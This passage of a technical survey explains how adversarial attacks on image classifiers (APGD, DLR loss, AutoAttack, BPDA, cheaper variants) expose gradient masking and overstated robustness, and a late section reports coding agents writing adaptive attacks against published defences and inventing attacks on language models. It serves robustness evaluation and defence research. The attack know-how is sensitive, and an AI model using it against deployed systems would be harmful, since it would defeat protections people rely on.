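3. Also halve it if the step size and the highest loss so far are both the same as at the previous checkpoint.
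4. After halving, continue from the image with the highest loss so far.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If APGD halves the step size at each of the first seven, it falls from 16 grey levels to an eighth of a grey level at a budget of 8/255. In a run of 1,000 steps the checkpoints come ten times as late, so APGD spends longer exploring with large steps. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement, to smooth the path:

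$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k,y))\big), \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

The halving rule would rescue the two-pixel attack on the loss *a* + 0.5*b* − 1.5*ab*, in which PGD started from (0, 0.2) with a step size of 0.5 and alternated between two points forever. Only every other step raises the loss, so the rule halves the step size to 0.25 and continues from the better point, (0.5, 0.7). The attack alternates again, and the step size drops to 0.125. Now the path turns towards the corner (1, −1), and the label is wrong six steps later. (This leaves out the smoothing term.)

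On the networks in the 1,000-step experiment, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD for every number of steps that Croce and Hein tried. They then compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD gave a lower accuracy than the best of the six versions on 32 of the 43. The exceptions were mainly networks on which PGD did best with the extreme step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein think these defences mask gradients, and that PGD with such large steps works as a kind of random search.

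### How cross-entropy gradients vanish

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x z_j \;-\; (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y$$

All the weights shrink as the network becomes more confident in the true class. With two classes and a gap *D* between their logits, both weights have the size 1/(1 + e^*D*), which is about 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Small weights would do no harm in exact arithmetic, because the signed step ignores the size of the gradient. At a gap of 1,000, however, the weight is about 10^−434, while the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45. The computer therefore stores the weight as zero, which makes the gradient and its sign zero, so the PGD step leaves the image unchanged.

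Rounding can distort the gradient well before that. At a gap of about 17, *p*ᵧ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so software that computes 1 − *p*ᵧ by subtraction gets zero. The gradient then keeps the term that raises the wrong logit but loses the term that lowers the true one.

A defender can cause this failure without making the network more robust. Multiplying every logit by 100 turns a gap of 10 into a gap of 1,000, but the largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels and the true robust accuracy don't change.

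Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. Even APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack made PGD much more effective. With a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, APGD reduced the accuracy to 41.2%.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

That loss is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR. Let $z_{(k)}$ be the *k*-th largest logit, and let *w* be the wrong class with the highest logit. Then

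$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has a higher logit than the true one. Multiplying all the logits by a constant *c* > 0 doesn't change the loss, because the numerator and denominator both scale by *c*. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either, because both are differences between logits.

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is the true one, the DLR is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 changes neither the DLR nor its gradient, but it makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. If an attack changes the original logits to 3.5, 4 and 1, the DLR rises to 0.17 and the predicted label is wrong.

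Earlier work by Carlini and Wagner used a simpler loss, the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the true class. It avoids the softmax but still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein measured average accuracy over the 43 networks with each loss. The PGD column shows results for the version of PGD that most often gave the lowest accuracy, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

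| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered average accuracy by 4 to 5 points, and replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by only 1 to 2. DLR and the Carlini–Wagner loss gave similar averages, but DLR is the safer choice because, on individual networks, the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

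DLR also has a targeted version, which aims at a chosen class *t*:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The denominator has to change because the original one equals the numerator when the true class has the largest logit and the target class has the third-largest. The loss would then be −1 whatever the logit values were, and its gradient would be zero.

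An untargeted gradient attack can also fail by moving towards the wrong class that seems easiest to reach at the start, when only a different class is within reach. Targeting each wrong class in turn prevents this. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of APGD did better than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one.

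### AutoAttack and the 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two existing attacks to make AutoAttack:

- APGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps in a single run.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, which on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is all of them.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as approximately linear and moves towards it, again for nine targets. It succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the budget.
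- Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It sees the network's output scores but not its weights, and makes up to 5,000 attempts per image.

An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The settings are the same for every model, so testers can't weaken the attacks by tuning them badly.

Among the 49 deterministic models in the 2020 evaluation, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48, and for eight the drop was more than 30 points. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than that of the original paper, which had used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, far more computation than AutoAttack needs. Even careful use of PGD could still overestimate robustness. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* had tuned the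 step size and checked the label at every step, but AutoAttack lowered its reported robust accuracy from 62.5% to 59.5%.

Some networks were almost immune to one of the four attacks but not to another:

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
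| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, replacement for softmax cross-entropy in training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, Jacobian regularization | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The third network had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. The cross-entropy loss caused the overestimate, so APGD's automatic step size did not prevent it.

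These errors can reverse a ranking, as errors in FGSM results can. The network with a published accuracy of 66.9% seemed about 20 points more robust than the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 47.0%, but under AutoAttack the first network was 17 points less robust.

### Why random search did best on MNIST

Square Attack was usually the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it gave the lowest accuracy of any single attack on eight of nine networks and tied on the ninth. Square Attack doesn't use the network's weights, so when it lowers accuracy more than attacks that do, that is a sign of masked gradients. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues the difference was only two points, which suggests that the masking was mild.

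Croce and Hein didn't isolate the cause, but the data and the size of the budget suggest one. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so a network can learn to ignore small changes to them. Suppose a unit in the first layer outputs max(0, *v* − 0.25) for a pixel with value *v*. For a background pixel at 0, the gradient through this unit stays zero until the pixel exceeds 0.25, so it doesn't show that moving the pixel to 0.3 would have an effect. Even a random start within the budget puts only about one background pixel in twelve above 0.25.

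Square Attack changes whole patches of pixels by the full budget and then checks whether the scores have moved in the right direction. On MNIST, it can therefore jump straight from 0 to 0.3 and detect the effect on the scores. On CIFAR-10, the budget is about a tenth as large and the gradient still points in a useful direction over most of that range, so Square Attack's random search wastes many attempts.

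Other results fit this explanation. PGD without momentum reached a much lower loss than APGD on the MNIST networks. Restarts also mattered more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 in Mosbach and colleagues' experiments. The starting point has more influence where the gradient is uninformative.

### Comparing attacks with proofs

For some networks, a verifier can show how close an attack comes to the true robust accuracy. The verifier proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of certain images, which gives a lower bound on that accuracy, and the attack gives an upper bound.

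One MNIST network in the 2020 evaluation had a verified lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true robust accuracy must lie between the two, so AutoAttack missed at most 64 of the 10,000 test images. The paper that introduced the network had reported 96.38% under attack, between 2.4 and 3.1 points too high. APGD with cross-entropy gave 95.32%, at least 1.4 points too high. Square Attack alone gave 93.97%.

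For CIFAR-10, RobustBench similarly lists a network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy without an attack is only 44.73%. Both networks were trained with a method that makes them easy to verify, and AutoAttack may be less accurate on other kinds of network.

Exact verification eliminates the gap between measured and true robust accuracy. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applied it to an MNIST network at a perturbation budget of 0.1. It found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exist for the rest, so the network's robust accuracy at that budget is exactly 95.62%.

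The method turns the network into a set of linear constraints plus some yes-or-no choices. A rectified linear unit with input *v* and output *r* = max(0, *v*) is either on or off, and a variable *a* records which. If *v* is known to lie between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the constraints are

$$r \ge 0,\qquad r \ge v,\qquad r \le u\,a,\qquad r \le v - l\,(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

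When *a* is 1, the constraints force *r* = *v*, and when *a* is 0, they force *r* = 0. The solver then searches for the allowed image on which a wrong logit exceeds the true class's logit by the most. If that largest excess is negative, no allowed image is an adversarial example.

Exact verification is so slow because the number of on–off patterns doubles with each undecided unit. But many units can't switch within a small budget, because their inputs stay positive or stay negative, so they need no yes-or-no variable. The method handled networks with more than 100,000 rectified linear units, though not at every budget or for every kind of training.

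In the same experiments, the solver found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack did on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Where a fixed ensemble fails

AutoAttack estimates the robustness of ordinary adversarially trained networks quite accurately. In tests on eleven CIFAR-10 entries from RobustBench, adding another targeted attack, MultiTargeted, to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points.

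PGD does worse on networks with unusual components. The table below lists cases where developers modified a network that was already robust. The last column gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached on the modified network.

| Modification | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse, different network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
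| CIFAR-10, neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All four modifications seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but under attacks suited to the modified networks, none scored better than the original. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard shows the same pattern as its CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

MeanSparse replaces a value inside the network with that value's mean when the two are close. Suppose the mean is 2 and MeanSparse turns everything between 1.5 and 2.5 into 2. At 2.2, a small change has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no sign that pushing the value past 2.5 would have an effect.

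The attack that lowered the MeanSparse results used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). BPDA runs the real network forwards but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth one when computing the gradient. If the replacement passes the value through unchanged, the gradient indicates which way to change the image. For the neural ODE network, testers also ran APGD on the original network and tried the resulting images on the modified one.

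These are adaptive attacks, meaning that they take account of how the particular defence works. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes the 2019 guidelines by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues as calling for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and checks for convergence, and describes AutoAttack as a response. AutoAttack provides the diversity, but its fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a defence that its designers have never seen.

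In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) points out that several of the models had nearly zero accuracy under those attacks, although they had appeared robust under AutoAttack. Many of the defences had already faced attacks that their designers considered adaptive.

Putting more effort into an attack can greatly lower the robust accuracy measured for the k-winners-take-all network. Its layers keep only their largest values, so the output jumps as the image changes and gradients are of little use. Croce and Hein measured 18.50% robust accuracy with the standard AutoAttack. Square Attack alone, with twice as many attempts per run and ten restarts, lowered accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. RobustBench now lists 7.40% after 30 restarts, and notes that an adaptive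 attack reduced a related network's accuracy to 0.16%.

### Randomized networks

Randomness in a network makes testing harder, because the gradient and even the label can change from one pass to the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over many passes. AutoAttack's version for randomized networks uses EoT, but according to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, it contains only gradient attacks.

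In that paper, ordinary classifiers with a small differentiable component in front resisted PGD and AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including FAB. Square Attack could expose the masked gradients, but it also failed when the classifier chose at random among several such networks, and the randomized version of AutoAttack doesn't include it anyway.

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a more recent case. Their CIFAR-10 network contains simulated oscillators that start in random states, and they did not train it on adversarial examples. Its accuracy at 8/255 was:

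| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| Randomized AutoAttack, 20 passes per gradient | 76.63% |
| PGD-100, 5 restarts, 5 passes per gradient | 76.10% |
| PGD-100 images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack did worse than the gradient attacks, as expected when gradients are informative. But the images from the ResNet-50, made without any knowledge of the oscillator network, did six points better than AutoAttack, which is strong evidence that the white-box attacks missed many adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues accept that the AutoAttack figure is not a worst case and that adaptive attacks might lower it further. Taking the worst result for each image across the existing attacks would probably give less than 70.59%.

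RobustBench avoids much of this problem by accepting only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time and do not run an optimization procedure to classify an image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue in *RobustBench* that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, partly to keep developers from designing defences around AutoAttack.

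WideResNet-94-16, a large network trained with 300 million synthetic images, leads the CIFAR-10 table in 2026. Its accuracy is 93.68% without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, where the network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed WideResNet-94-16 first in June. *VanillaBench*, from July, names the first MeanSparse network as the most robust, at 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack had already reduced that to 73.10%.

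### AI agents that write adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks take expert time because someone has to understand the defence and change the attack to suit it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work. They collected 51 implementations of published image defences and added 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to produce adversarial images within the usual budgets. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half its clean level.

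The agent had to run the defence on an image, make the calculation differentiable, try FGSM and then extend FGSM to PGD. FGSM was only a quick check that the gradient pointed in a useful direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on real defences in the first version of the study, completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively.

Most failures came before the agent reached FGSM, often because it couldn't find a differentiable substitute for part of the defence. In one case it wrote a custom gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. When PGD failed because the gradients were misleading, the agent never found the right fix. It could program the standard attacks but had trouble adapting them to the defence.

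Results improved within months. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. They also report that their best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Coding agents have become much more capable since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do. An agent's failure to break a defence still doesn't prove that the defence is robust, for the same reason that PGD's failure doesn't.

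Agents can also invent attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), they developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that every new defence should be tested against this kind of automated search.

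## The cost of an attack and ways to cut it

More steps, more restarts and more kinds of attack can all lower the measured accuracy, but they take more computation. A tester can skip some of that computation without changing the result. Other ways to save computation change the attack and usually weaken it, so it matters how many errors the changed attack misses.

### Units of cost

An iteration is one update of the attacked image. Each PGD iteration computes one gradient, which takes a forward pass and a backward pass through the network. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count each pass as one query, so a PGD iteration uses two queries. Wall-clock time is how long the attack runs on a particular computer.

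The number of steps or gradient computations can be a misleading measure of an attack's running time. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, timed several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18. A hundred steps of APGD took 289 seconds, while a hundred steps of FAB took 2,181 because its untargeted version computes a gradient for every class at each step. Square Attack uses only forward passes and computes no gradients, but it took 3,768 seconds.

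A query count includes both forward and backward passes but leaves out any preparation. For example, an attack called LAFEAT trains new modules for each network it attacks, as Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. Tuning also adds computation, since a tester who tries five step sizes and reports only the best result has run five attacks. Wall-clock time can include all of this, but it depends on the hardware, the program and the network. PGD-20 took 60 seconds on the ResNet-18 and 416 seconds on a larger network.

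The table shows how long it takes to attack 10,000 test images if PGD runs every step on every image. The PGD and FGSM times are estimates based on the speed of PGD-20 on the ResNet-18, about 3,300 gradient computations per second.

| Attack | Gradient computations | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10,000 | 20,000 | 3 seconds |
| PGD, 20 steps | 200,000 | 400,000 | 1 minute |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 10 million | 20 million | 50 minutes |
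| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 20 million | 40 million | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| AutoAttack, if it broke no image | 19 million | about 97 million | about 3.5 hours |

Ten million gradient computations are enough for 200 training passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so testing a network can take as long as training it.

### What AutoAttack spends on an image it cannot break

AutoAttack runs each of its four attacks only on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image that survives them all goes through 1,000 steps of APGD, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 attempts by Square Attack. APGD and FAB together take 1,900 backward passes, and all the attacks together take about 7,800 forward passes, apparently because FAB makes two per step. The total is about 9,700 passes, compared with 40 for PGD-20.

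Published counts match this estimate. Liu and colleagues recorded 51.2 million forward and 12.9 million backward passes when running AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network, which kept 65.88% accuracy under the attack. Dividing by the 6,588 images that survived gives about 7,770 forward and 1,960 backward passes per image. These averages are slightly too high because the attack also ran some of the passes on images it broke.

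Gao and colleagues put the worst case at 440 times the running time of PGD-20, which seems too high. Multiplying the time for untargeted FAB by nine gives their figure, but targeted FAB doesn't need a gradient for every class. Their complete run of the targeted AutoAttack took 5,970 seconds, with 46% of the images surviving. If every image had survived, the run would have taken a little over 200 times as long as PGD-20.

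AutoAttack is therefore slowest on the most robust networks. In the ℓ∞ tests of Scionis and colleagues, its average number of queries per image ranged from 183 on a network with 0% accuracy under attack to 6,691 on one with 67.8%.

### Stopping when an image is broken

Once an attack has changed the network's label for an image, later steps can't make that image count as correct again, so the attack can stop and move on to the next image. Images that the network misclassifies from the start need no attack.

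Doldo and colleagues measured how many steps PGD needed to succeed on 12 robust networks from RobustBench, using a step size of ε/4. Among the images that PGD broke, the median number of steps was 2 for one network and 3 for the other eleven. Some images took hundreds of steps, so a limit of three would have missed them. The standard PGD programs in three common libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, did not check for success during a run, so they always took every step.

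Running 1,000 PGD steps on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 10 million steps. For one of the 12 networks, from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, skipping the images it already misclassifies and stopping on each remaining image once the attack succeeds reduces that to 6.2 million. More than 99% of those 6.2 million steps go to images that PGD never breaks.

The saving is much larger on an undefended network. Liu and colleagues tested one on 5,000 ImageNet images, and both AutoAttack and their own attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. AutoAttack used about 100 backward passes for each correctly classified image, which suggests that it finished its first 100-step run even after the network had misclassified the image. Their attack stops at the first success and needed fewer than two passes per image.

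Early stopping can also lower the reported accuracy compared with checking only the last image of each run, because it counts errors that a later step would have undone.

Running the fast attacks in an ensemble first can also save time, because it leaves fewer images for the slow ones. The order doesn't change the worst result for each image. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the four attacks in an untargeted version of AutoAttack took 6,543 seconds when each ran on its own, but 3,885 seconds in sequence.

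A tester can sometimes rule out a model early. Scionis and colleagues built an ensemble that can stop at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image and resume later. At 8/255, one CIFAR-10 model had 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 queries, while another still had 66.7% after 12,000. More queries could only lower the first model's accuracy, so it would also rank below the second after the full 12,000. This doesn't prove that the second model is more robust, because 66.7% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

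### Detecting cycles in PGD

Early stopping does nothing for the images that PGD can't break. On many of these, Doldo and colleagues noticed, PGD returns to a perturbation it has already visited. Their algorithm uses this to end the run:

1. Start from the original image, with an empty record of perturbations.
2. Take one PGD step.
3. If the label is now wrong, stop and count the image as broken.
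4. If the new perturbation is already in the record, stop and count the image as unbroken.
5. Otherwise, add the perturbation to the record and take another step, unless the run has reached its limit.

The algorithm works because each perturbation completely determines the next one:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = F\big(\delta^{(t)}\big)$$

*F* is one PGD step, including the gradient computation and the projection. If the perturbation at step *t* equals the one at an earlier step *s*, PGD will repeat the steps from *s* to *t* forever. The network classified the image correctly at each of those steps, so running more steps can't produce an error.

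This holds only if the step size is fixed, the attack does not use momentum, and both the network and the gradient computation are deterministic. Momentum would make the next step depend on the previous movement as well. A random starting point is allowed, because the randomness ends before the first step. APGD does not meet these conditions because it changes its step size and uses momentum.

The result is exact only in that it matches a full run of PGD. In the two-pixel example, cycle detection would stop the run that alternates between (0, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.7) after three steps and count the image as unbroken, although a run with a smaller step size would have found the error.

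Cycles are common because a fixed step size limits each pixel to a few values. With steps of ε/4 from the original image, each pixel can change by only nine different amounts between −ε and ε, plus a few more if it reaches black or white. Many pixels stay at −ε or ε while others alternate between two values. Doldo and colleagues often saw cycles of length two. Cycles of four or more steps were much more common on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet.

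Storing every perturbation would take a lot of memory, so the program multiplies each one by a fixed random vector and stores a hash of the resulting number. Two different perturbations could give the same number in a run of 1,000 steps, because a single-precision number can take only about 8 million values between 1 and 2. A program could guard against this by checking further steps to confirm a match. In the published tests, the accuracies with and without cycle detection were identical to two decimal places.

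The table lists seven CIFAR networks by their short RobustBench names and gives the results with a limit of 1,000 steps. Both step counts include early stopping, so the savings come from cycle detection alone.

| Network | Steps without detection | Steps with detection | Reduction in steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Carmon2019 | 6.21 million | 3.37 million | 45.75% | 35.40% |
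| XCiT-L12 | 5.92 million | 0.27 million | 95.36% | 94.97% |
| R18-ddpm | 5.97 million | 0.22 million | 96.38% | 93.15% |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| XCiT-L12 | 3.90 million | 0.17 million | 95.63% | 95.44% |
| WRN-70-16 | 4.83 million | 0.18 million | 96.18% | 96.08% |
| Improving-edm | 4.53 million | 4.45 million | 1.70% | −1.94% |
| Improving-trades | 4.05 million | 3.98 million | 1.68% | −0.28% |

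On five ImageNet networks, the number of steps fell by between 42% and 92%. The savings vary so much because cycles start at very different times. For unbroken images, the median run ended after 33 steps on R18-ddpm and 442 on Carmon2019. On the last two CIFAR-100 networks, the attack ran all 1,000 steps for most unbroken images, and checking for cycles made it slightly slower.

A tester can also use the saved steps for restarts. Doldo and colleagues tried this with a total of 500 steps per image, jumping to a new random point whenever a cycle appeared. Accuracy on the three CIFAR-10 networks fell by only 0.10 to 0.27 percentage points. PGD itself limits these estimates. Carmon2019's accuracy was 62.0% after 1,000 steps of PGD, compared with 59.5% under AutoAttack.

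### Using fewer steps or fewer images

If everything else about the attack stays the same, taking fewer steps can only raise the measured accuracy. But a better step size can more than make up for the missing steps. On Gao and colleagues' ResNet-18, accuracy was 51.14% after 20 steps of 0.003 and 49.52% after 10 steps of 4/255. The second attack took half the computation and caused more errors. A tester should therefore try a few step sizes on a small sample of images before adding steps.

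Using fewer images does not weaken the attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* describes running AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images, about a tenth the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. At 50% accuracy, a sample of this size gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. That is small enough to tell a network with 40% accuracy from one with 60%, but too large to separate two networks that differ by half a point.

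### Adaptive Auto Attack

Several researchers have designed attacks to get close to AutoAttack's result with much less computation. Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), by Liu and colleagues, learns where to start its search and stops attacking images that seem too hard.

Each run of A³ begins with a few steps that push the network's logits in some direction. The first round uses random directions, and later rounds favour those that preceded successful attacks. On most networks, the useful directions lower the true class's logit and raise a wrong class's logit. On some networks that probably mask their gradients, starting by raising the true class's logit helped.

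Before each restart, A³ ranks the remaining images by loss and drops those with the lowest. It drops none at first and up to 97% later, while increasing the number of steps for the rest. Dropped images count as correct, so the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

On nearly 50 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, A³ gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack every time, by 0.1 percentage points on average. It used about a tenth as many forward passes and less than a fifth as many backward passes. It also gave slightly lower accuracies on two MNIST networks, 96.31% instead of 96.34% and 92.71% instead of 92.76%. The MNIST results are encouraging because A³ has no random search like Square Attack's, which was usually the strongest part of AutoAttack on MNIST.

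A³ saved less computation on three CIFAR-10 networks that showed signs of gradient masking, where it needed more than a third of AutoAttack's forward passes and about two-thirds of its backward passes. But it reduced the networks' accuracy to between 34% and 36%, while PGD with the same loss and four restarts reduced it only to between 55% and 67%.

### The minimum-margin and probability margin attacks

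The minimum-margin attack of Gao and colleagues is closer to ordinary PGD. Its loss is the logit of a chosen wrong class minus the logit of the true class, and its step size follows APGD's rule. The fast version, MM3, targets the three wrong classes to which the model gives the highest probabilities on the original image. It runs up to 20 steps for each class, starting with the most likely, and stops at the first success. If all three attempts fail, the attack takes 60 gradient computations for that image, however many classes the dataset has.

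| Attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 51.14% | 60 s |
| MM3 | 46.69% | 126 s |
| MM+ (nine classes, 100 steps each) | 46.11% | 1,421 s |
| AutoAttack, untargeted version | 46.43% | 3,885 s |
| AutoAttack, targeted version | 46.12% | 5,970 s |

MM3 took twice as long as PGD-20 and removed most of PGD-20's overestimate of accuracy under attack. MM3's estimate was further off on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, where it gave 49.15% and the targeted AutoAttack gave 47.36%. A fast attack like MM3 is most useful for checking a network after every pass of training. Over 100 passes, these checks would take about three and a half hours with MM3 and four and a half days with the untargeted AutoAttack.

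Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, use probabilities in place of logits. Their probability margin attack, PMA, maximizes

$$L = p_w - p_y$$

where *p*ᵧ is the probability of the true class and *p*_w is the highest probability of any wrong class. It takes 100 steps. For the first 25 it works on only one of the two terms, which is meant to give the remaining steps a better starting point.

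Xie and colleagues tested PMA on 29 of the highest-ranked networks on RobustBench, and it took 3% of AutoAttack's running time. On the ten CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under PMA ranged from 0.03 points below accuracy under AutoAttack to 0.37 points above. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it was always slightly higher than under AutoAttack. PMA+, which adds a targeted APGD attack, took 25% of AutoAttack's running time and lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack did on all 29 networks.

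Both papers found that 2–3% of AutoAttack's running time was usually enough to come within about half a percentage point of its accuracy estimate on CIFAR-10, and that a quarter was enough to match it. An estimate that matches AutoAttack's can still be too high. Xie and colleagues combined PMA with 16 other attacks and reduced the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network, which mixes classifiers, to 67.07%, compared with 68.06% under AutoAttack.

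Their results also cast doubt on the explanation that MM3 succeeds because it uses plain logit differences. In 20-step tests, Gao and colleagues found more errors with plain logit differences than with the targeted DLR loss, 5,219 compared with 5,078. Xie and colleagues tried both losses in the 100-step attack that they added to PMA. DLR did at least as well on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, and no difference exceeded 0.05 points. The choice between the two losses seems to matter mainly when the attack is short.

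### What the cheap attacks leave out

MM3 and PMA leave out random search, which can expose masked gradients. PMA also builds its loss from probabilities, so its gradient can vanish, like that of cross-entropy, when the gaps between the logits are very large. Xie and colleagues tested 29 networks from the top of public leaderboards, where this problem is unlikely to appear. PMA+ is safer because its targeted attack uses DLR.

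*MixedNUTS* (2024) reports that FAB and Square Attack were much slower than APGD on its base classifiers and rarely succeeded on an image where APGD had failed. It therefore sensibly omits them when estimating how close images are to being misclassified, which it does to choose settings, but keeps them in the final robustness test.

### Steps to failure

A PGD run also records the step at which each image is first misclassified, which accuracy leaves out. If the attack starts from the original image and takes steps of ε/4, an image misclassified at step 2 or 3 has changed by at most half or three-quarters of the budget, respectively. Most of the misclassified images in Doldo and colleagues' tests failed this early, so changes well below the full budget were enough to fool their networks on those images.

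In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) studied steps to failure on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing. The study compared three versions of a small network, one trained on clean images and two trained against PGD. The accuracies below are for PGD-20 with three restarts.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
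| PGD, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded one 20-step run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network, at a budget of 0.1. The network trained on clean images usually failed at the first step. The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses (0.39 and 0.44), even though their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concludes that the number of steps to failure clearly separates the three networks, while average loss does not.

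The comparison is less convincing than it looks because it uses losses at a budget of 0.1 but accuracies at 0.2. At 0.1, the accuracies of the two adversarially trained networks differ by only 2.3 points, so we should expect similar losses. The accuracies also imply that about 85% and 89% of the images these networks classify correctly stay correctly classified through all 20 steps at that budget, so the number of steps to failure can't separate the networks very sharply. The study also covers only one dataset and one small network design, uses a single start for each recorded run, and does not include AutoAttack.

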